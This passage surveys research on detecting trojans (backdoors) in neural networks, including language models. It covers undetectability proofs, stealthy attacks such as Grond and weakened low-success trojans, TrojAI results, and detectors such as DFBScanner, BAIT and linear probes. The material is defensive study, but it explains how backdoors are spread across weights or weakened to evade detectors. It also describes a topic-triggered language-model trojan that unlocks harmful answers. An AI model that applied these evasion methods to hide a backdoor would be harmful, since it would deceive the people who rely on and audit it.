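The experiments also reveal a difference from the noised copies. The theorem lets the defender use ordinary test data, so measuring accuracy counts as an efficient detector. Here are the accuracies for ResNet-18, a common image classifier:

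| Images | Noised copy | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| SVHN house numbers | 94.3% | 85.2% |

If accuracy is roughly normally distributed with the reported spread between runs, ranking the networks by accuracy alone would give an AUROC of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies as layers grow without limit, but the guarantee clearly did not yet hold at the size tested. The vision transformers lost much less accuracy, between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

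Choudhary and colleagues tested only three detectors: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The last two extend trigger inversion to a network's internal features, and none of the three checks the weights for traces of a trojan. For each detector, the researchers measured the absolute difference between the share of trojaned networks it flagged and the share of noised copies it flagged. The differences averaged 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively.

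The guessing baseline of 0 given for these figures is too low. Each figure is an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so with ten networks on each side, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged all the networks or none in most settings, so its low figure is little evidence about the attack. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, but samples of ten are too small to tell whether that was chance.

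A trojan that nobody can detect may still be removable. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers on about 730 clean house-number images, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, the vision transformer's trojan still worked more than 99% of the time after similar retraining.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of retraining, leaves it unchanged. But a network that retraining can't change would itself arouse suspicion. They also propose averaging the network's answers over noisy versions of each input, which blocks triggers that change the input by less than the noise does.

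### Stealth in parameters without a proof

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences that prune or retrain suspicious neurons against twelve attacks designed to have inconspicuous triggers or internal features. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one of these defences, because the trojan depended on a few prominent neurons.

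The Grond attack spreads the trojan over many neurons. Its success rate still averaged about 92% after four pruning defences. Five model-level detectors flagged between 0% and 25% of the Grond networks, depending on the detector and on how much training data the attacker had poisoned.

All five detectors use trigger inversion, so these results are evidence about only one family of detectors. Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report how many clean networks each detector flagged in the same test. Neural Cleanse's highest detection rate, 25%, is close to the one in five clean ten-label networks that its threshold could flag by chance. The researchers also didn't test a classifier trained on the weights of labelled Grond networks. Such a classifier might do well, because it learns patterns shared across networks, and the attack repeatedly adjusts every network by the same rule.

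A later study with two of the same authors, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), found that attacks that hide in one place tend to leave traces elsewhere. It measured how much ten attacks changed the input image, the network's internal features and its parameters. No attack kept all three changes small. Grond changed the parameters little, but its trigger changed images more than most triggers did. Its success rate also fell from 92.9% on CIFAR-10 to 58.7% on the harder CIFAR-100.

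Whether a trojan stands out in a model's parameters depends on how they are measured. An attack that used a single channel per layer stood out on two parameter measures but much less on a third, which combined the values differently. Some of these measures also require the real trigger, so a defender who doesn't have it may be unable to detect even a large footprint. Tajalli and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can cover every possible detection strategy, so evading a list of defences can't establish that a trojan leaves no trace.

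### Why the proofs don't reach trained trojans

The white-box proofs depend on knowing the exact distribution of clean weights. An attacker who knows that clean weights are independent random numbers can design a substitute and calculate how closely its distribution matches. The trojaned networks in the 2022 challenge were trained by gradient descent, and nobody can calculate the total variation distance between their distribution and that of clean networks. Researchers can show that this distance is large by building a detector that works, but they have no way to show that it is small.

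Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a trojan planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. If a training procedure can install a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that is as hard to reconstruct as a digital signature. The signature attack avoids this limit because the attacker builds the signature checker directly into the network.

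Kaneko's definition seems to cover the evasive trojans of Mazeika, Zou and colleagues, since their triggers enter training through stamped images and the outputs assigned to them. But the defender in the theorem has examples of triggered inputs, which a model-level detector doesn't have. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly separates from detecting a trojan.

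Proofs that trojans must leave traces also apply only to narrow cases. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) proves that trojaned and clean networks differ in how their neurons are connected, but only for one artificial data distribution and networks with eight hidden neurons. For classifiers trained on real images, it remains open whether an attacker could remove every trace that an efficient detector could use.

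## Do the findings hold for larger models?

The Final Round's near-perfect detectors worked on five-layer digit-recognition networks. Models available for download today can have billions of parameters. The broadest evidence on how detection changes with size comes from TrojAI, whose test models ranged from small classifiers to language models with seven billion parameters.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models to learn from, and that it weakens considerably on large ones. They say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. In the 2022 challenge, by contrast, detectors that analysed weights succeeded, while Neural Cleanse and ABS did badly.

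### Size or variety?

A team at the International Computer Science Institute trained classifiers on statistics of each layer's weights, such as means, norms and eigenvalues. The table compares the classifiers' AUROCs with the best that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. A dash means they list no score.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
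| 12, malware | 99% | – |
| 13, object detection | 75% | 93% |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 99% | 100% |
| 15, question answering | 95% | – |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 95% | 100% |
| 17, malware | 99% | 99% |
| 18, malware | 72% | 71% |
| 19, language models | – | 100% |

Trigger inversion has a large lead only in object detection. Some of the scores in the trigger inversion column come from detectors that don't reconstruct a trigger. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and error, the research institute SRI measured how strongly small changes in what the model observes affect its choices, and trained a classifier on the results.

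Size doesn't explain the gap in round 13 very well. In round 10, which was also about object detection, the linear weight classifier and the best trigger-inversion method both scored 96%. The Purdue University team behind that method points out that round 10 used two architectures and one dataset, while round 13 used a wider range of both. A classifier trained on example networks becomes less accurate when those networks are more varied, whatever their size.

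Later TrojAI rounds also provided fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. That hurts a weight classifier much more than a trigger search. TrojAI trained its models from scratch when it could, but made its language models by fine-tuning public ones. Fine-tuning makes weight analysis easier, though, because the defender can subtract the original model's weights and examine what changed. People usually fine-tune large models too, so a defender who has the original may find a trojan in a large model more easily than in a small one trained from scratch.

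Trigger inversion can be too slow at scale. In object detection, it has to search over pairs of classes and many possible boxes in each image. According to the Purdue team, older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed about 50 hours per model in round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. The team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds by running short searches and continuing only with the most promising boxes.

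These searches are less conclusive against highly specific trojans, which respond only to their exact trigger. For such trojans, ODSCAN often recovered a patch that worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Clean object detectors have patches that work more than half the time too, so ODSCAN also had to use the model's confidence. An evasive trojan trained for specificity would be harder to detect because of this overlap.

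### Room to hide

Reese and colleagues attribute the weakness of weight analysis on large models to spare capacity. If a network needs nearly all its weights for its main task, a trojan has to change weights that matter, and the change stands out. If the network is much larger than its task requires, an attacker can build the trojan from small changes across weights the network hardly uses.

Suppose a trojan has to raise the target label's score by 10, and the trigger switches on *k* inputs to the last layer, each with a value of 1. If the trojan splits this increase evenly across the *k* weights, each weight rises by 10/*k*. Suppose also that clean weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05.

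- With 10 inputs, each weight rises by 1, or 20 standard deviations. Any one of them gives the trojan away.
- With 1,000 inputs, each weight rises by 0.01, a fifth of a standard deviation, and no single weight looks unusual. But their total still rises by 10, which is more than six times its natural standard deviation of 1.6.
- With 100,000 inputs, the total's natural standard deviation is 15.8. Even a detector that knew exactly which weights to add up would have an AUROC of only 67%.

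The total becomes less useful as layers widen if the weights vary as much in wide layers as in narrow ones. However, common methods for choosing starting weights make them smaller in wider layers. If their standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, a detector that knows which weights to add up works equally well as the network grows. A real detector still has to learn which weights matter, which takes more examples when there are more weights.

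In a direct test of the hypothesis, the International Computer Science Institute's team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection got worse as models grew. The team urges caution because larger models yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. Trojans may also be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

A simulation in the same report gives the hypothesis little support. Researchers trained networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons to separate two colours of points on a plane. Each neuron is either on or off, so a layer has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The researchers measured how much of this capacity the training data left unused. In simple arrangements of points, a trojan changed the measure by at least 0.45 for one colour and 0.70 for the other. Retraining alone typically changed it by up to about 0.46,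 so the smaller effect was barely distinguishable from noise.

When the points formed two spirals, which are harder to separate, the trojan's effect was only about 0.03. If spare capacity hides trojans, this trojan should have been easier to see because the task was harder. The spiral trojan affected both colours instead of one, which may account for the difference. The comparison also used only one network size.

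The 2022 challenge data don't show a simple decline with size either. The linear classifier with sorted weights did better on the photograph networks than on the smaller digit networks, although the photograph tasks were also harder.

### Four factors that affect detectability

The programme's Indiana University team, which included Di Tang, analysed detectability without reference to model size. It started from Tang's distance between the normal task and the trojaned one, and showed that four quantities control it:

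- *p* is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the trojan.
- *β* is how heavily the trojaned task weights triggered inputs, relative to the same inputs without the trigger.
- *κ* is how much rarer the triggered inputs are than the untriggered ones in ordinary data.
- *Δ* measures how much the trojan changes the outputs on triggered inputs.

When *κβ* is at least 1, the distance *d* satisfies

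(*β*/*Z* − (1 − *Δ*)/*κ*) *p* ≤ *d* ≤ (*β*/*Z*) *p*,

where *Z* = 1 − *p*/*κ* + *βp* keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

Ordinary digit images never contain the corner square, so *κ* is practically infinite and the two bounds meet. If the square works on all digits except 8, *p* is about 0.9. With *β* at 0.1, the distance is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083. If the square works only on 3s, *p* is about 0.1 and the distance drops to about 0.010. A trojan limited to one class is therefore much closer to the normal task, which fits the earlier finding that searches for a universal trigger miss such trojans.

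In practice, *p* also rises when slightly altered triggers still activate the trojan, and *β* rises when the trojan changes answers on inputs without a trigger. Training for specificity reduces both. The analysis describes the model's behavior, so it can't be used to predict how visible the trojan will be in the weights of a small or large network.

### Clean models that look trojaned

A detector for large models must also handle weaknesses that nobody planted. Johns Hopkins researchers in TrojAI found that, across the first twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) had been misclassified as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share ranged from 1% to 14% between rounds.

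Some of these models may contain natural trojans, like the antlers that ABS found. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to associate cows with grass. But a false alarm doesn't prove that such a pattern exists. The Johns Hopkins team found that the misclassified models had often gone through stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset, out of eleven. Detectors may instead generalise badly to models trained in unusual ways.

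The Purdue team reports that natural triggers are common in models without adversarial training, such as those in round 2. Yet only two of that round's 72 clean models fooled half the teams. Either the best detectors had learned to reject natural triggers, or many of the false alarms in other rounds had a different cause.

Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to reject natural triggers. When a search finds a trigger that makes a model classify one class as another, Ex-Ray compares the features the trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If a trigger makes the model classify cats as dogs by adding the features that normally distinguish dogs from cats, Ex-Ray labels it natural. Adding this check to ABS improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

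### Trojans that work only some of the time

The 2022 challenge's 97% minimum for attack success gave detectors a strong effect to find. An attacker outside a contest can settle for less.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute ran TrojAI's detectors on models that the organisers had excluded because their trojans worked too rarely. In the question-answering round, official trojans had to score above 0.75 on the measure of attack success, while most of the excluded ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median detector lost less than five points of AUROC, so the weaker trojans were only slightly harder to detect.

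In the language-model round, four detectors scored 100% on the official models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On twelve trojaned models with less reliable triggers, some of the four did much worse, and the worst fell to roughly chance. With so few models, a detector that guessed could easily score anywhere from 34% to 66%, so the exact scores mean little, but a drop from 100% to chance is too large to be luck.

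In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) trained ordinary trojans into image classifiers, then continued training to weaken the trojans until the trigger rarely worked. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer detectors, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor, caught the original trojans but missed the weakened ones.

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger and scores how effectively the best one it finds produces a single label:

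| Images | Clean network | Ordinary trojan | Weakened trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Riaz and Yu count all three weakened trojans as missed because DeBackdoor classified them as clean. But each still scored higher than the clean network for the same task. If that held across many networks, the AUROC could remain high and the defender would mainly need a lower threshold. One comparison per dataset is too few to tell. The experiment also doesn't show whether a weight classifier would detect the extra training, because none of the four detectors learns from labelled examples of trojaned networks.

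A weak trojan can still be useful to an attacker who keeps a copy of the model and tests inputs privately. If the trigger works on 5% of images and the attempts are independent, trying 59 images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. This is enough for an attacker who can choose which photograph to submit to a face recognition system, but it doesn't help one who needs a particular image to be misread.

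Riaz and Yu also looked at triggered images on which the weakened trojan failed. Adjusting the pixels to produce the target label took about two steps, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean network. Both the images and the network differ in this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the trojan's contribution. Thirty steps also takes a computer little work, so an attacker with a copy of a clean network could fool it too. The trojan had a clearer advantage in durability, since blurring the images and reducing their colour depth removed 80% of the pixel-by-pixel attacks but almost none of the trojan's effect.

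The formal definition of a weak trojan is broad enough to include any success rate above zero and below a chosen limit. At the bottom of that range, a trojan may be no more effective than patterns that already exist in clean networks. Such a trojan is hard to detect, but it gives the attacker little that a clean network wouldn't.

### Newer detectors and the attacks they faced

At least one recent result conflicts with the claim that weight analysis fails on larger networks. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested DFBScanner, which reads only a classifier's final layer. For each label, it computes up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight, the spread of the weights and the bias. It averages a selected set of them into one score per label and compares these scores with the average scores of clean networks. If they differ too much, it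 flags the network and names the highest-scoring label as the target.

DFBScanner caught 97.2% of 4,320 trojaned networks and raised false alarms on 4.2% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. The networks included vision transformers and had up to 200 labels. On the 200-label images, it caught 98.2% of the trojans, a higher share than on the ten-label photographs.

DFBScanner needs example networks but no images. Yu and colleagues selected its indicators and thresholds using another 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks, and matched the settings to each dataset and architecture.

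The older test, which checks for a label with an unusually high average weight in the last layer, did much worse. On a smaller set of 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks from this benchmark, it caught 64% of the trojans and flagged 11% of the clean networks. Yu and colleagues found that some trojans raise the target label's bias or change the shape of its weight distribution without changing its average weight. These trojans came from ordinary attacks that were not designed to evade the test.

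DFBScanner's main detection rates exclude 240 networks that were trained with two attacks designed to evade the detector. Those rates come from published attacks, many of which hide the trigger in the image without trying to make the final layer look clean. An evasive trojan that stays close to a clean network's weights would be a harder test.

The evidence for Mirzaei's DISTIL, which uses an image generator to guide its search for a trigger, has a similar gap. Its main results come from BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks that predates DISTIL and so can't contain trojans trained to evade it.

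### Language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words can't change gradually the way pixel values can. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. Many ordinary words also look like triggers because they rightly change the model's answer. For example, adding "magnificent" to a film review pushes a model that judges reviews towards "positive".

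*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a detector called BABI. It tests single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends them by one token and repeats. For three-token triggers, this means checking about five million candidates instead of 27 trillion. BABI also penalises candidates whose internal representations resemble those of genuine examples of the suspected answer, which lowers the rank of words like "magnificent".

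The detector BABI separated five trojaned models from five clean ones and recovered some or all of the planted phrase "Tell me seriously". All ten were copies of one small language model that could give only two answers, and the triggers worked at least 98% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't test BABI on trojans trained to evade it.

TrojAI's perfect score on language models came from Purdue's BAIT, which searches for a trojan's output instead of its trigger. The trojans in round 19 made a model produce a fixed piece of text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. To find that text, BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response, and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. This works because training on a fixed sentence makes each word strongly predict the next, even when the trigger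 is absent. Across 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%, while adapted trigger searches averaged 61%.

BAIT works only if the attacker's output is a fixed text. Reese and colleagues describe a trojan by Grimes and colleagues that activates when the conversation is about a certain topic, such as computer science, and makes the model willing to answer harmful requests. The model's responses have no set wording for BAIT to find.

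Trojans of this kind help to explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores in round 19 don't contradict this assessment, because they were for a much easier kind of trojan. But the assessment is partly a prediction, since the programme ended before testing larger models, reasoning models or agents.

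A trojan may be easier to recognise while it is active. The Software Engineering Institute trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect when a trojan was about to produce its output. The best probes, one per trojan, had a mean AUROC of 93.5%. Detection was almost perfect when the output came directly after the trigger, but the mean fell to 86.5% for trojans whose output could come later. The probes had to be trained with the real trigger, so they can't screen an unfamiliar model. In a June 2026 language-model study, evasion also worked against a held-out probe, but a redesigned test set restored detection.

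### When few models are trojaned

Even a detector that worked equally well on models of every size could be of little use for screening a public repository, where trojans are presumably rare. If a share *π* of models contain trojans, and the detector catches a share *t* of them while falsely flagging a share *f* of clean models, the probability that a flagged model is trojaned is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

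If a repository held 100,000 models, 100 of them trojaned, a scan with DFBScanner's rates on its full benchmark would catch about 97 of the trojans and flag about 4,190 clean models. Only 2.3% of the flagged models would be trojaned. In the benchmark itself, 99.6% of flagged models were trojaned, because trojaned networks outnumbered clean ones by eleven to one.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common trojans are. Two detectors with an AUROC of 99% could give very different results on this repository:

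- The first ranks 99 of the trojaned models above every clean one and the last trojaned model below them all. An analyst who checks the 99 most suspicious models finds 99 trojans.
- The second ranks 999 clean models above every trojaned one, and the other 98,901 clean models below. An analyst who checks the 999 most suspicious models finds none.

A detector with a perfect score on a small test could still have the same problem. The Final Round contained 500 clean networks. If a detector with a preset threshold raised no false alarms on them, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would flag about 600 clean models in the repository, or six for every trojan.

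A second detector can reduce the number of false alarms. If trigger inversion confirmed 90% of the trojans that DFBScanner caught and only 5% of its false alarms, about 87 trojans and 210 clean models would still be flagged. This calculation assumes that trigger inversion is no more likely to be wrong about the clean models DFBScanner flagged than about other clean models. But at least half of TrojAI's teams misclassified each of 126 clean models, which suggests that detectors often make the same mistakes.
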